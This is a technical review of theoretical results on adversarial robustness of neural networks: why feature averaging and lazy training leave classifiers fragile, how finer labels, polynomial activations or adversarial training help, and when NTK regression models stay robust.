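Frei and colleagues prove that every such stationary point classifies new data well, but a perturbation with length on the order of √(d/k) changes nearly every prediction (Theorem 4.2). The theorem requires each class to contain a fixed share of the clusters. The perturbation is a multiple of Σ yⱼμⱼ, and the same perturbation, up to sign, works on nearly all inputs and on all networks gradient flow could converge to. Using a wider network or a different initialization does not remove this vulnerability.

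A linear classifier with weights w = Σ yⱼμⱼ/d shows where √(d/k) comes from. If the centres are exactly perpendicular, its output at each centre is the correct label, +1 or −1. Its weight vector has length √(k/d), so a perturbation of length √(d/k) can bring the output to zero. With d = 10,000 and k = 100, that length is 10, whereas half the distance between two centres is about 71. Frei and colleagues show that the trained ReLU networks, though not linear, are similarly sensitive to all k cluster directions at once.

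The minimization problem also suggests why training combines the clusters. A unit with weights w and output weight a adds at least |a|‖w‖ to ½‖θ‖², with equality when |a| = ‖w‖. For a network to output 1 on each of 50 perpendicular clusters, the minimum addition is √50/√d with a single unit that responds to their sum and 50/√d with 50 separate units, about seven times as much. This comparison is not a proof, since a stationary point need not have the smallest possible norm. These networks are not robust even though their weights move far from their starting values, so feature learning alone does not make a network robust.

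Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Feature Averaging*, determine what the weights look like. (This is a different team from Li and Li, with one author in common.) Their clusters have exactly perpendicular centres, and they train only the hidden layer of a two-layer ReLU network, from very small random weights. They prove that after a finite number of steps, the weights of every unit for class s are approximately

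w ≈ λ · Σ over clusters j in class s of μⱼ/‖μⱼ‖²

with the same λ for all units (Theorem 4.5). Ordinary accuracy is nearly perfect, while robust accuracy is nearly zero at a radius of order √(d/k).

In the proof, every unit for the positive class is active on every positive training example after the first step of gradient descent. The gradient from each cluster's examples then moves the weights of all these units towards that cluster's centre. If the network classifies one cluster less confidently than the rest, the loss is steeper there, so that cluster's gradient is larger until the confidence evens out. The clusters' contributions therefore stay nearly equal, and no unit specializes in one cluster.

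In their simulations, averaging persisted as the number of examples increased from 1,000 to 50,000, but it depended on a small learning rate and small initial weights. Larger initial weights would not necessarily make the network robust, because Frei and colleagues' theorem holds for any initialization from which gradient flow reaches a low enough loss.

### More detailed labels as a remedy

Averaging happens when the labels don't distinguish between clusters in the same class. Li and colleagues therefore train a network to predict the cluster, then add up the predicted probabilities of the clusters in each class. With cluster labels, each unit's weights converge to a multiple of a single centre, and the resulting binary classifier withstands perturbations of order √d (Theorem 4.7). This is the largest order possible, because the distance between centres is also of order √d.

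The labels alone do not guarantee this outcome. Suppose the unit for cluster j has weights equal to μⱼ plus the sum of all the centres in its class. Its response to cluster j is then twice its response to each other cluster in the class, which is enough to predict the cluster with very low loss. But this network is still fragile at a radius of order √(d/k) (Proposition 4.8). Whether the remedy works therefore depends on which low-loss solution gradient descent reaches.

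Li and colleagues also tested the effect of more detailed labels on image data. They divided the ten CIFAR-10 classes into two groups of five and trained a small two-layer network on features from a ResNet18 pretrained on CIFAR-10. With one label per group, the weights for each group pointed about equally towards the average features of all five of its classes, while with one label per class, the weights for each class pointed mainly towards that class's own features. However, the pretrained network may have already separated the classes, so this experiment tests averaging only in the final layers. When they trained ResNet18 networks from scratch on CIFAR-10 and MNIST, training with ten labels gave higher robust accuracy on the two-class task than training with two.

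### Changing the activation instead

Min and Vidal (2024), in *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?*, keep the binary labels and change the activation. For an input x of length 1, their unit's output before the output weight is

ReLU(w·x) · cos(x, w)^(p−1)

where cos(x, w) is the cosine of the angle between the input and the weights. Setting p = 1 gives the ordinary ReLU, and a larger p reduces the response to inputs that are poorly aligned with the unit.

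The activation determines which direction a unit turns towards early in training. Each cluster of the unit's own class pulls on it with a strength proportional to cos(μⱼ, w)^(p−1). Suppose a unit's cosines with two centres are 0.8 and 0.6. When p = 1, both pull equally and the unit turns towards their average. When p = 2, the pulls are proportional to 0.8 and 0.6, as in the unit's current direction, so it does not turn. When p = 3, the pulls are proportional to 0.64 and 0.36, and the unit turns towards the nearer centre. Min and Vidal prove a version of this for a simplified dataset containing only the cluster centres (Theorem 2). They conjecture that full training leads to averaged features when p = 1 and separate ones when p is at least 3 but not too large.

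Li and colleagues later proved the conjecture for p = 1 in their own setting, with fixed output weights. In *Gradient Flow Provably Learns Robust Classifiers for Orthonormal GMMs*, Min and Vidal (2025) proved that gradient flow with a polynomial ReLU finds an optimally robust classifier for data from perpendicular Gaussian clusters, without training on adversarial examples.

Separate weight vectors are not enough for robustness, though. In an example with 50 positive and 50 negative clusters whose centres have length 1, each cluster has its own ordinary ReLU unit without a bias. An attacker starting from a positive centre can move a distance b towards each of the 50 negative centres, which adds 50b to the negative score but requires a perturbation of length only b√50. If the attacker also weakens the positive feature slightly, a total length of 1/√51, or about 0.14, is enough to bring the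 output to zero. The corresponding length for the averaged classifier is 1/√100 = 0.10, so separating the weights improves robustness very little.

If the units square their responses, the negative score rises by only 50b², the squared length of that part of the perturbation. Spreading the attack over many clusters then has no advantage, and the required length rises to √2/2 (about 0.71). Min and Vidal prove that a classifier with separate features reaches this radius for every p ≥ 2 (Theorem 1). The bias of −2 in Frei and colleagues' construction also prevents many weak responses from adding up, as does the conversion of scores to probabilities in Li and colleagues' method. In their experiments, however, Li and colleagues subtracted the summed scores directly, so the measured gains do not depend on that conversion.

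On real data, Min and Vidal's networks became more robust as p increased, with no loss of ordinary accuracy. One task was to tell odd from even MNIST digits. Another was to classify object photographs from Caltech256, with its 256 categories merged into ten groups. Averaging may not explain the whole gain, because the units in the odd-even task did not learn individual digits, and robustness also improved on ordinary digit classification, which has no merged classes. The activation may help simply by weakening a unit's response to poorly aligned inputs.

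### Adversarial training on clustered data

None of the theorems about clusters covers adversarial training, so the most direct evidence is a simulation by Li and colleagues with ten clusters in 3,072 dimensions. They trained a wider network than before against PGD attacks, using binary labels, and got the best robustness at an ℓ₂ radius of 40, about half the distance between two cluster centres. The weights became more separated and the network more robust than under standard training, but less so than under training with cluster labels.

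So adversarial training can partly make up for missing labels. The averaged weights already contain every cluster feature, but no unit responds to one of them alone. Adversarial training here neither removes a small impurity from a feature nor replaces a fragile feature in the data with a robust one.

### Where the accounts disagree

Allen-Zhu and Li hold that adversarial training learns few new features and discards few old ones. In Li and Li's theorem, it learns new robust features and stops the network from relying on fragile ones. (Yuanzhi Li is an author of both works.) The table compares these accounts with feature averaging. The last column gives the correlation between a unit's weights before and after a standard-trained network is adversarially trained. Only the purification entry describes a case the original theory covers, and the other two are extrapolations.

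| Account | Unit after standard training | Change needed for robustness | Expected correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purification (Allen-Zhu and Li) | One robust feature plus a small dense mixture | Remove the mixture | Close to 1 |
| Strengthening (Li and Li) | Mostly a non-robust feature | Learn the robust feature | Low in units that learn it |
| Separation (Li and colleagues) | Equal sum of the class's cluster features | Respond to one cluster | About 1/√(clusters per class) |

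The different starting points may explain some of the disagreement. Li and Li train from random weights, so the network has to learn its features during adversarial training, whereas purification concerns a network that has already had standard training. But this probably explains only a small part of the disagreement, since Li and Li's network also goes through an early phase much like standard training. In the patch model, a standard-trained network has a large B and a small A. If adversarial training started from there, the attack would be at full strength from the first step and would erase the non-robust feature, so the loss would rise, A would start to grow, and the network would still learn a new robust feature. This goes beyond what Li and Li prove, because their growth formula covers only early training from random weights.

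The difference between the data models matters more. In the sparse coding model, the allowed attack is too weak to erase any single dictionary element, and standard training has already found the elements the network needs. In the patch model, the attack can erase a feature that predicts the label, and standard training stops before learning the robust alternative. Both theorems can be true, so the disagreement is about which model better describes real images.

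The correlations that Allen-Zhu and Li measured on CIFAR-10 give some support to purification. Suppose a unit starts as Bv and ends as Au + Bv. The correlation between its initial and final weights is then B/√(A² + B²). A correlation of 0.8 means that A is only 0.75 times B, while in Li and Li's account A ends up much larger. Complete separation of five averaged clusters would give a correlation of 1/√5, or about 0.45.

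However, the robust feature might grow in different units from those that learned the non-robust one. Cubic growth favours whichever units point most towards u at the start, and there is no reason for these to be the units that point most towards v. Most units would then keep a high correlation while a few changed a lot. Averaging over units would hide this, as would excluding units that barely moved during standard training.

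A better test would look at what adversarial training adds to each unit. Let w be the weights before adversarial training and w′ the weights after it, and write

w′ = cw + r, with r perpendicular to w

The vector r contains everything that changed apart from the unit's scale along w. Each account predicts something different about how r responds to images:

- If adversarial training strengthens robust features, r points mainly towards u, so r·x should help to identify the unit's class even when the images are under attack.
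- If it purifies features, r is mostly the dense mixture with its sign reversed, and r·x should not help to identify the class under attack.
- If it separates averaged features, r·x should be positive for one cluster and negative for other clusters in the same class, with little response to the opposite class.

For a deep network, this test would need Allen-Zhu and Li's layer-by-layer procedure and a comparison network that continues standard training for just as long.

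Repeating the test at several radii would help too. In the example with sums of 27 and 100, a full-strength attack of radius 0.2 reduces the sums to about 22 for the robust feature and 51 for the non-robust one, so the non-robust feature still grows faster. The robust feature overtakes it only above a radius of about 0.45. The strengthening account therefore predicts that r shifts from mostly non-robust features to mostly robust ones as the radius grows. Purification predicts that r is mainly a reversed mixture at every radius small enough for the original features to survive. The rise and fall of the feature counts in *Superposition as Lossy Compression* suggests that the answer depends on the radius.

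## Why networks whose features barely move cannot be made robust

The purification, strengthening and separation accounts disagree about how a unit's weights must change for a network to become robust, but all of them assume that the weights do change. Two theorems show that some lazy networks, which only reweight their initial features, are fragile however they are trained. Allen-Zhu and Li prove one for sparse data, where fixed random features cannot filter out a large number of small signals. Wang, Mianjy and colleagues (2022) prove the other in *Adversarial Robustness is at Odds with Lazy Training*. It holds for any inputs of fixed norm, because the fragility comes from the random initial weights.

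### Small signals that fixed features cannot ignore

Allen-Zhu and Li's theorem (5.6) is about the neural tangent kernel of a two-layer network, which gives functions of the form

p(x) = Σᵢ (vᵢ·x) · 1[unit i was on at x before training]

where the last factor is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The theorem covers every function of this form, whatever vectors vᵢ training chooses.

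The inputs come from the sparse coding model, and each of the k active dictionary elements (out of d) typically has a strength of about 1/√k. The network has at most d^C units, for some constant C. Then there is a constant c > 0 such that, for k = d^c and an ℓ∞ radius of τ = 1/d^c, every function in the class has a robust error of at least

(1 − o(1)) / 2

where o(1) stands for something that goes to zero as d grows. This holds with high probability over the random starting weights. (The main text prints k = 1/d^c, which would mean less than one active element per input. The full statement in Appendix G allows any k from d^(c/100) to d^(0.5 − c/100), so k = d^c must be what the main text means.)

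A classifier that always answered +1 would also have a robust error of about one half, so no function in the class does much better than guessing. Yet the data can be classified robustly at this radius. At k = d^c, a typical active element has strength d^(−c/2), far larger than the radius when d is large, so the attack cannot hide it. Allen-Zhu and Li also prove that adversarial training makes the two-layer network robust at the same radius when it can move the features.

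A robust classifier for such data must respond to active elements but not to the small amounts that an attacker adds to inactive ones. Suppose that the dictionary elements are the coordinate axes and that d = 10,000. An input has 25 active elements, each of strength 0.2 and pointing towards the correct label, and the attack can change every coordinate by 0.05. A linear classifier that sums the coordinates outputs 5 before the attack and −495 after it. A network with one unit per element and a threshold of 0.1 still outputs 25 × (0.2 − 0.05 − 0.1) = 1.25 after the attack, because the inactive coordinates never reach the threshold.

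Polynomials can weaken small signals but cannot silence them. If the classifier raises each coordinate to an odd power before adding them up, the attack leaves the following totals:

| Power | Active elements | Inactive elements, d = 10,000 | Inactive elements, d = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.75 | −499 | −50,000 |
| 3 | 0.084 | −1.2 | −125 |
| 5 | 0.0019 | −0.0031 | −0.31 |
| 7 | 0.000043 | −0.0000078 | −0.00078 |

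The seventh power is high enough for the active elements to outweigh the inactive ones with 10,000 coordinates, but not with a million. In general, the inactive elements contribute about d·τ^D for a power D, so for any fixed power the attack succeeds once the dimension is large enough. A corollary of the theorem (5.7) gives the corresponding impossibility result for low-degree polynomials.

The kernel has the same problem even though its units switch on and off, because their random starting weights determine when they switch. Those weights contain a random amount of every dictionary element, so whether a unit is on depends on the whole input. To produce a response to one element that stays at zero and then rises, the model has to combine many of these units. Averaged over the rest of the input, each unit's contribution is a smooth function of that element's strength, which a low-degree polynomial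 approximates well. Adding units can bring the response closer to a threshold, but a number of units polynomial in d is not enough.

This is a heuristic, not the proof, but it fits a condition in the proof, τ^(100,000(C+1)) ≥ 1/d. With D = 100,000(C+1), the condition becomes d·τ^D ≥ 1, so the "degree" D grows with C, the exponent of the width.

Even for a network only as wide as its input (C = 1), the condition forces the constant c to be at most 1/200,000. For a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 input values, the radius 1/d^c would then be above 0.9999, and it would not fall to one half until d reached 2^200,000. The radius is small only in that it goes to zero as d grows. The theorem as proved therefore gives no usable number for a real image classifier, although the constant is probably far from the best possible and the example with powers shows the same effect at ordinary sizes.

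### One gradient step against a lazy network

Wang and colleagues study the network itself, where Allen-Zhu and Li study its kernel, and they limit how far the weights can move. Their network is

f(x) = (1/√m) Σₛ aₛ ReLU(wₛ·x)

with m hidden units. Each output weight aₛ is +1 or −1 at random and stays fixed. Each hidden weight vector starts with d independent standard normal entries, and every input has length 1. The lazy region is the set of all networks in which every unit is still within C₀/√m of its starting weights, for some constant C₀. Earlier analyses of wide networks proved that gradient descent can fit the training data without leaving a region of this size.

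They prove (Theorem 3.1) that for any given input, with high probability over the starting weights, one step of length only order 1/√d along the input gradient changes the sign of f. This holds for all networks in the lazy region at once.

In high dimensions, a small change to the input can usually flip the sign of a random linear model's output. Let f(x) = w·x, where w has d independent standard normal entries. For an input of length 1, the output is also standard normal, so it usually lies between −2 and 2. The input gradient is w, and its length is about √d. Moving the input a distance s against the gradient lowers the output by about s√d, so a distance of 2/√d is enough to change the sign of nearly any positive output. At d = 10,000, that distance is 0.02, or 2% of the input's length.

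Wang and colleagues build on a 2021 proof by Bubeck and colleagues that the same thing happens in wide ReLU networks before training. To extend the proof to lazily trained networks, they need to show that three facts still hold after small weight changes.

The output has to stay of order 1. At the start, each of the m terms in the sum is of order 1 and has a random sign, so the terms largely cancel and the sum is of order √m. Dividing by √m makes the output of order 1. Moving one unit's weights by C₀/√m changes its term by at most C₀/√m, and hence the output by at most C₀/m. Moving all m units therefore changes the output by at most C₀. The region has this size because the bound on the output would no longer be constant if the units could move further than order 1/√m.

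The input gradient has to stay of order √d. It equals

∇f(x) = (1/√m) Σ aₛwₛ, summed over the units that are on at x

At the start, about m/2 units are on, each with a random sign and a weight vector of length about √d. The sum of these signed vectors has length about √(m/2) · √d, and dividing by √m gives a gradient of length about √(d/2). Training can change the gradient by moving the weight vectors, which contributes at most C₀, or by switching units on or off. A unit can switch only if wₛ·x started within C₀/√m of zero, and at most about C₀√m of the m units start that close. The effect of these switches on the gradient is small compared with √d, and Wang and colleagues show that the gradient's length stays above √d/4.

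Finally, the gradient must change little over the length of the step, or the attack direction would soon stop working. In a ReLU network, the gradient changes only where units switch on or off. A typical perturbation of length 1/√d changes wₛ·x by about 1/√d, so at d = 10,000 fewer than 1% of the units switch.

With these facts the rest is short. Suppose f(x) is positive, and let Δ be the largest change in the gradient along the step. For a step δ against the gradient,

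f(x + δ) ≤ f(x) − ‖δ‖ · (‖∇f(x)‖ − Δ)

If f(x) is at most B, the gradient norm is at least √d/4, and Δ is at most √d/8, then any step longer than 8B/√d makes the output negative, as long as those bounds still hold along the step. The step's length is η times the gradient norm, so η is only of order 1/d.

### The width window

The theorem requires a width m between about d^2.4 and exp(d^0.24), up to constants. Both limits come from the last of the three facts. Because the attack direction depends on the weights, the proof has to show that few units switch for every short perturbation and every allowed weight change at once, not just for one fixed perturbation. It checks a fine grid of cases, and the number of cases grows so quickly with d that the network needs many units for the averages to be reliable in all of them. Wider networks need a finer grid, which adds powers of log m to the bounds.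 Past a certain width, these terms are no longer small compared with √d.

For MNIST images, with d = 784, the lower limit is about 8.8 million units. The upper limit is about 140 if its constant is 1, in which case no number of units would satisfy both limits until d reached roughly three million. Wang and colleagues don't give the constants, and better bounds might widen the range a great deal. But like Allen-Zhu and Li's theorem, this one describes what happens as the dimension grows, so evidence about networks of ordinary size has to come from experiments.

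### A robust error of at least 0.9

Theorem 3.1 is about one input at a time. Corollary 3.2 uses it to show that, for any data distribution on inputs of length 1, with high probability every network in the lazy region has a robust error of at least 0.9 at a radius of order 1/√d, up to logarithmic factors.

An input is safe here if at least one network in the lazy region keeps its prediction on that input under the attack. If the theorem fails for a given input with probability at most γ, then on average at most a fraction γ of the inputs is safe. By Markov's inequality, the probability that more than 10% are safe is at most 10γ. Otherwise, every network in the region is fragile on the same inputs, which make up at least 90% of the total.

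This is worse than guessing, whereas Allen-Zhu and Li's bound is not. The corollary would hold even if every label were +1, so the fragility does not depend on the difficulty of the task. A linear classifier could very easily separate two groups of inputs at opposite ends of the sphere robustly, but a lazy network would still be fragile on them. The fragility comes from the random starting weights, which give the network a large input gradient in directions unrelated to the labels. Lazy training leaves almost all of that gradient in place.

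Wang and colleagues' perturbation is also much shorter than the one in Allen-Zhu and Li's theorem. In the example with 10,000 coordinates, changing each coordinate by 0.05 gives a perturbation of Euclidean length 5, five times the length of the input, whereas Wang and colleagues' attack would need a length of order 0.01.

Shrinking all the weights by the same factor leaves every prediction unchanged. Wang and colleagues point out that the theorem therefore also holds for any network that can be rescaled into the lazy region, however far its weights are from their starting values.

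### Experiments on zeros and ones

Wang and colleagues tested these predictions on the MNIST digits 0 and 1, with 12,665 training images and 2,115 test images. They trained two-layer networks of the kind in the theorem and varied d between 25 and 784 by reducing the resolution of the images.

One set of experiments used standard training with widths of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000, and stopped training if any unit's weights moved further than C₀/√m from their starting values. All the networks had a test error below 1%. For each test image, the researchers then looked for the smallest single gradient step that changed the prediction. As d increased, the gradient's length grew roughly like √d, the step size shrank like 1/d, and the perturbation's length relative to the input shrank like 1/√d. At d = 784, even the widest network had only about a ninetieth of the units the theorem requires, so the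 pattern extends well beyond the proven range.

They also varied C₀ from 10 to 40 at a width of 100,000. Networks with a larger C₀, which could move further, needed larger perturbations to reverse their predictions. This fits the proof, where the bound on the output depends on C₀. A larger C₀ allows a lazy network to make more confident predictions, which are harder to reverse.

In a second set of experiments, the researchers used adversarial training against PGD attacks. They repeatedly projected the weights back into the lazy region during training, which kept each unit within a distance V of where it started. This projection is not a normal part of adversarial training, but it did not reduce ordinary accuracy on this easy task. They then measured accuracy under PGD attacks on the test images.

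With a width of 1,000 and C₀ = 10, so that V was 0.316, the networks withstood small perturbations, but their robust accuracy dropped abruptly at a perturbation length of about 5/√d and was zero slightly above it. For inputs of length 1 and d = 784, this threshold is about 0.18. The perturbation length at which adversarial training failed depended on dimension as predicted.

The researchers then fixed d at 784 and the perturbation length at 0.2, and varied the width and V. Robust accuracy again changed abruptly, near V = 25/√m. Adversarial training produced networks that were completely robust to the PGD attack when the units could move further than this, but robust accuracy quickly fell to zero when they had to stay closer. Wang and colleagues conclude that robustness may require going beyond the lazy regime.

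That conclusion is reasonable, but 25/√m is a very short distance. With 1,000 units it is 0.79, while a unit's starting weight vector has a length of about √784 = 28. A unit can therefore cross the transition when its weight vector moves by about 3% of its starting length. The correlation between its starting and final weights would still be above 0.999, and by the measure that Allen-Zhu and Li applied to deep networks, its feature would not have changed.

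The theorem still applies past the transition, since it allows any constant C₀, including 25 or 100, but the perturbation it guarantees gets longer as C₀ increases. A network becomes robust at a fixed radius once its output is large enough relative to the gradient left over from initialization. That gradient is of order √d, so C₀ must grow at least as fast as √d. At d = 784, √d is 28, which is close to the 25 in the experiment, but one dataset and one radius are not enough to confirm the relation.

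The theorem therefore does not prove the stronger claim that robust networks must learn new features. On easy data, a network may be robust as long as the useful part of its function outweighs the random part, and a wide network can achieve this with tiny changes to each unit.

### Why the training method makes no difference

Both theorems describe what an entire set of networks can do, regardless of the loss function, learning rate or training examples. If the set contains no robust network, then no method that stays inside it, including adversarial training, can find one. A stronger attack during training, more data or a better optimizer would not change this.

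An earlier paper, *Convergence of Adversarial Training in Overparametrized Neural Networks* (2019), appears to contradict this, because it shows that adversarial training of sufficiently wide networks reaches a small robust training loss while the weights stay near their starting values. According to Wang and colleagues, this proof assumes that a robust network exists near the starting point. The proof then establishes that adversarial training gets close to the best network in that neighbourhood, which does not make the trained network robust if even the best one is fragile. The 2019 result also bounds the loss only on the training examples, whereas Corollary 3.2 is about new inputs.

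Wang and colleagues suggest that the assumption may be false, and it is false in their own setting. They ignore some differences from the earlier work that they describe as potentially unimportant, including its tied output weights, but those weights might matter. If the units start in pairs with identical hidden weights and opposite output weights, each pair cancels, so the network's output and input gradient are initially zero everywhere. The attack would then lack the large leftover gradient it depends on, and the proof of Theorem 3.1 would not work.

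Pairing the units would not get around Allen-Zhu and Li's theorem, because the theorem places no limit on the vectors vᵢ and already covers every way of cancelling the starting function. In their setting, the obstacle is that each unit keeps switching on for the same inputs, and even large weight changes would not help if they left this pattern unchanged. The units have to become sensitive to individual dictionary elements, which is a much more specific change than moving a certain distance from the start.

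The 2019 work also has a result of its own that suggests something similar. It measures the richness of a class of models by its VC dimension, the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. A class that can fit any n examples robustly in d dimensions needs a VC dimension of at least order nd. Some network architectures can fit n examples without robustness with a VC dimension of at most order n log n. So robust fitting can require a richer class of functions than ordinary fitting. This result does not establish whether training has to change the features, because adding more fixed features can also enrich a class.

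### Necessary but not sufficient

The theorems have the form "if a network is lazy, it is fragile", so a robust network in the same setting cannot be lazy. But a network can stop being lazy and still be fragile, and there are clear cases of this.

Theorem 5.1 of Allen-Zhu and Li shows that standard training learns the features of the sparse data and classifies new inputs well, but leaves the network fragile because of the dense mixtures. The averaged networks of Frei and colleagues also classify well but are fragile.

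The impossibility results therefore leave most of a theory of adversarial training still to be developed. They rule out explanations in which adversarial training makes a lazy network robust by choosing a better combination of its fixed features. They don't support purification over strengthening or separation, since all three accounts involve networks that have left the lazy region.

They also can't explain why adversarial training makes ordinary image networks more robust. Allen-Zhu and Li's CIFAR-10 networks were no longer lazy after standard training, so the robustness they later gained from adversarial training must have come from something other than leaving the lazy regime.

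## When kernel models are robust, and how kernels change during training

A lazy network can be as robust as any other method when the assumptions of the impossibility theorems don't hold. *Adversarial Robustness of NTK Neural Networks* (Hou, Peng and Yang, 2026) proves this for regression, where the network predicts a number instead of a class. It also proves that the same kind of network becomes fragile if training continues until it fits every noisy label.

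### Stopping early

Hou and colleagues assume n noisy measurements Y = f\*(X) + ξ of an unknown function f\*, taken at random inputs X in a d-dimensional unit cube. They measure a trained model f̂ by its adversarial risk:

R = E [ max over ‖x′ − X‖₂ ≤ r of (f̂(x′) − f\*(X))² ]

Here r is the attack radius, written τ in the earlier formulas. The attacker moves the input from X to x′, but the right answer is still f\*(X). If f\* is smooth, even a perfect copy of it has a risk of order r², because f\* changes between X and x′.

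The last quantity they need is the smoothness s of the target. Roughly, f\* has smoothness s if its derivatives up to order s have finite average squares. (A definition through the Fourier transform extends this to fractional s.) Among all such functions whose overall size, the Sobolev norm, stays below a fixed bound, the best worst-case risk that any method can guarantee is of order

r^(2 min(1, s)) + n^(−2s/(2s+d))

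The first term is the error the attack adds, and no amount of data removes it. The second is the usual error of learning from n examples without an attacker. Ignoring constants, with d = 5, s = 3, n = 10,000 and r = 0.05, the first term is 0.0025 and the second is about 0.0066.

A sufficiently wide network reaches this rate with standard training alone if s > d/2 and training stops at time n^((d+1)/(2s+d)) (Theorem 4.2).

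The proof bounds the adversarial risk by twice the ordinary error plus twice the amount by which f̂ itself varies within the attacker's reach. In one dimension the second part is easy to control. For a function g with derivative g′, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

(g(x′) − g(x))² ≤ r · ∫ g′(t)² dt, taken over all t within r of x

For each point t, the x values within r of t span a length of at most 2r. If inputs are uniformly distributed, the average of the right-hand side is therefore at most 2r² ∫ g′(t)² dt. So if a function's squared slope is small on average, an attack can't change its output much at a typical input.

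Early stopping keeps the slopes small because gradient flow fits some components of the labels much sooner than others. These components lie along the eigenvectors of Θ(X, X), the matrix of kernel values between training inputs. By time t, training has fitted a share 1 − e^(−λt/n) of the component with eigenvalue λ. At t = n, that is nearly all of a component with λ = 10, but only 1% of one with λ = 0.01.

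Completely fitting a component of size c adds c²/λ to the function's squared norm in the kernel's function space. For the component with λ = 0.01, that would be 100c², but by t = n training has added only about 0.01c². For this kernel, the norm is equivalent to the Sobolev norm with s = (d+1)/2, so bounding it also limits how much the function varies.

### Fitting the noise

If training never stops, the model ends up fitting every noisy label exactly. Hou and colleagues prove that, with Gaussian noise and a bounded target, the adversarial risk of such a model is at least a constant times log(n rᵈ) if n rᵈ grows without limit (Theorem 5.1). Here n rᵈ is proportional to the number of training inputs within the attacker's reach.

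A rough calculation shows where the logarithm comes from. The model outputs the noisy label at each training input, so the attacker can move to whichever nearby training input has the most noise. Among N independent Gaussian errors with standard deviation σ, the largest is about σ√(2 log N), so the squared error is about 2σ² log N. The risk therefore diverges slowly as N grows, from about 9σ² with 100 training inputs in reach to about 28σ² with a million.

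The bound already holds at finite times above n^(1+6/d) (Theorem 5.3). For n = 1,000, d = 5 and s = 3, the recommended stopping time is about 43, while this theorem applies only above about 4 million. Neither theorem determines when between these two times the model stops being robust.

A model with low ordinary error can still be vulnerable to attack. Hou and colleagues also consider a kernel with a narrow spike added to it. The resulting model fits all the noise, yet its ordinary error goes to zero as the data grow. It follows each noisy label only within a tiny neighbourhood of the training point, where a random test input almost never lands. An attacker can move an input there on purpose, so the adversarial risk grows as before (Theorem 5.5). Hao and Zhang described similar harm earlier, in *The Surprising Harmfulness of Benign Overfitting for Adversarial Robustness* (2024), for linear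 models and two-layer NTK networks, but according to Hou and colleagues that paper's assumptions effectively reduce the NTK to a linear model.

In experiments with the exact kernel, the adversarial risk first fell and then rose during training on all three datasets: a noisy sine curve, a five-dimensional version of it, and a medical dataset with ten variables. The rise was steep for the sine curve, while for the other two the risk levelled off at a high value. Hou and colleagues take all three results as confirmation of the lower bound, which seems generous, because with d = 10 and r = 0.05, n rᵈ reaches 1 only with ten trillion examples.

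According to Hou and colleagues, a 2025 analysis by Fu and Wang shows that even adversarial training eventually makes wide networks less robust if it continues for too long.

For image classifiers, label noise is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The divergence theorem applies only when the model has to fit noise and many training examples lie within the attack radius. Most labels in image datasets are correct, and in 3,072 dimensions a small ball around one image usually contains no other images.

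### Why this does not contradict the lower bounds

Hou and colleagues hold d fixed while n grows, and their constants may depend on d in any way. The lower bounds of Wang and colleagues and of Allen-Zhu and Li instead describe what happens as d grows. At d = 5, a perturbation of length 1/√d has length about 0.45, nearly half that of a unit-length input, which few people would call small.

The targets must also be very smooth. For a CIFAR-10 image, the condition s > d/2 would require more than 1,536 derivatives. Smooth functions can robustly classify Allen-Zhu and Li's sparse data in any fixed dimension, but the upper bound requires their Sobolev norms to stay below a common bound as d grows, and nothing guarantees that.

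Regression is also more forgiving than classification in one respect. The constant multiplying r² grows with the slope of the target. If that slope is of order √d, a perturbation of length 1/√d can change the target itself by order 1. A model can then achieve the best possible rate and still change the sign of its output under a tiny perturbation.

Finally, the network starts from a different function. Hou and colleagues use a mirrored initialization, in which two copies g₁ and g₂ of a network start with the same random weights and the output is

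f(x) = (g₁(x) − g₂(x)) / √2

Mirroring makes f and its input gradient zero for every input at the start, but it keeps the random initial features and does not change the kernel. The gradient of f is ∇g₁/√2 with respect to the first copy's weights and −∇g₂/√2 with respect to the second's. The minus signs cancel in the inner product that defines the kernel, and the two halves add up to the kernel of a single copy.

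### Whether lazy networks are still fragile after mirroring

Mirroring removes the initial gradient that the proof by Wang and colleagues relies on. A small construction shows that their conclusion is false with mirroring.

Suppose the m units in their two-layer network come in pairs that share the same hidden weights but have output weights of +1 and −1. For any vector u of length 1, we can move the hidden weights of every +1 unit by 2u/√m and those of every −1 unit by −2u/√m. All the weights stay in the lazy region if C₀ is at least 2.

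If both units of a pair are on, their difference is 4u·x/√m, and after the division by √m the pair adds 4u·x/m to the output. About half of the m/2 pairs are on, so

f(x) ≈ (m/4) · (4u·x/m) = u·x

with an error that vanishes as the width grows. Suppose that u·x is at least 0.5 for every input in one class and at most −0.5 for every input in the other. Then it takes a perturbation of length about 0.5 to change a prediction, whatever the dimension. Without mirroring, every lazy network would be fragile on the same data at a radius of order 1/√d.

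The fragility in their theorem therefore comes from the random initial function, not from lazy training itself. The construction also affects how to interpret the 2019 convergence result for adversarial training, which assumes that a robust network exists near the starting point. This assumption is true with a mirrored start and data this easy, but it is still false on Allen-Zhu and Li's sparse data.

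### Sensitivity from the start and from the target

Dohmatob and Bietti (2022), in *On the (Non-)Robustness of Two-Layer Neural Networks in Different Learning Regimes*, try to measure the two sources of fragility separately. Their inputs are standard Gaussian vectors in d dimensions, and the target is a quadratic function

f\*(x) = xᵀBx − tr(B)

where B is a symmetric matrix with no negative eigenvalues. The networks have m hidden units and unlimited training data, and m and d grow in proportion. Their measure of robustness is the average squared length of the input gradient, divided by the same average for the target:

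E‖∇f(x)‖² / E‖∇f\*(x)‖²

A larger value means a less robust model, so "relative sensitivity" is a better name. For a small radius τ, the average squared change in the output under the worst perturbation is about τ² E‖∇f(x)‖². The measure does not cover larger perturbations or how many predictions change.

The table gives the relative sensitivity and the test error in four cases. A model that always predicts zero has a test error of 1. Γ is the covariance matrix of the random hidden weights and has trace 1. ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries, and α = tr(BΓ)/(‖B‖‖Γ‖) measures how well the random weights match the target.

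| Network | Relative sensitivity | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained, quadratic units | (1 + ‖Γ‖²)/‖B‖² | 1 + (1 + ‖Γ‖²)/‖B‖² |
| Only output weights trained, m/d → ∞ | α² | 1 − α² |
| Neural tangent model without the initial function, B a multiple of the identity | m/d, at most 1 | 1 − m/d, at least 0 |
| Hidden weights fully trained, quadratic units | share of ‖B‖² in the m largest eigenvalues | 1 minus that share |

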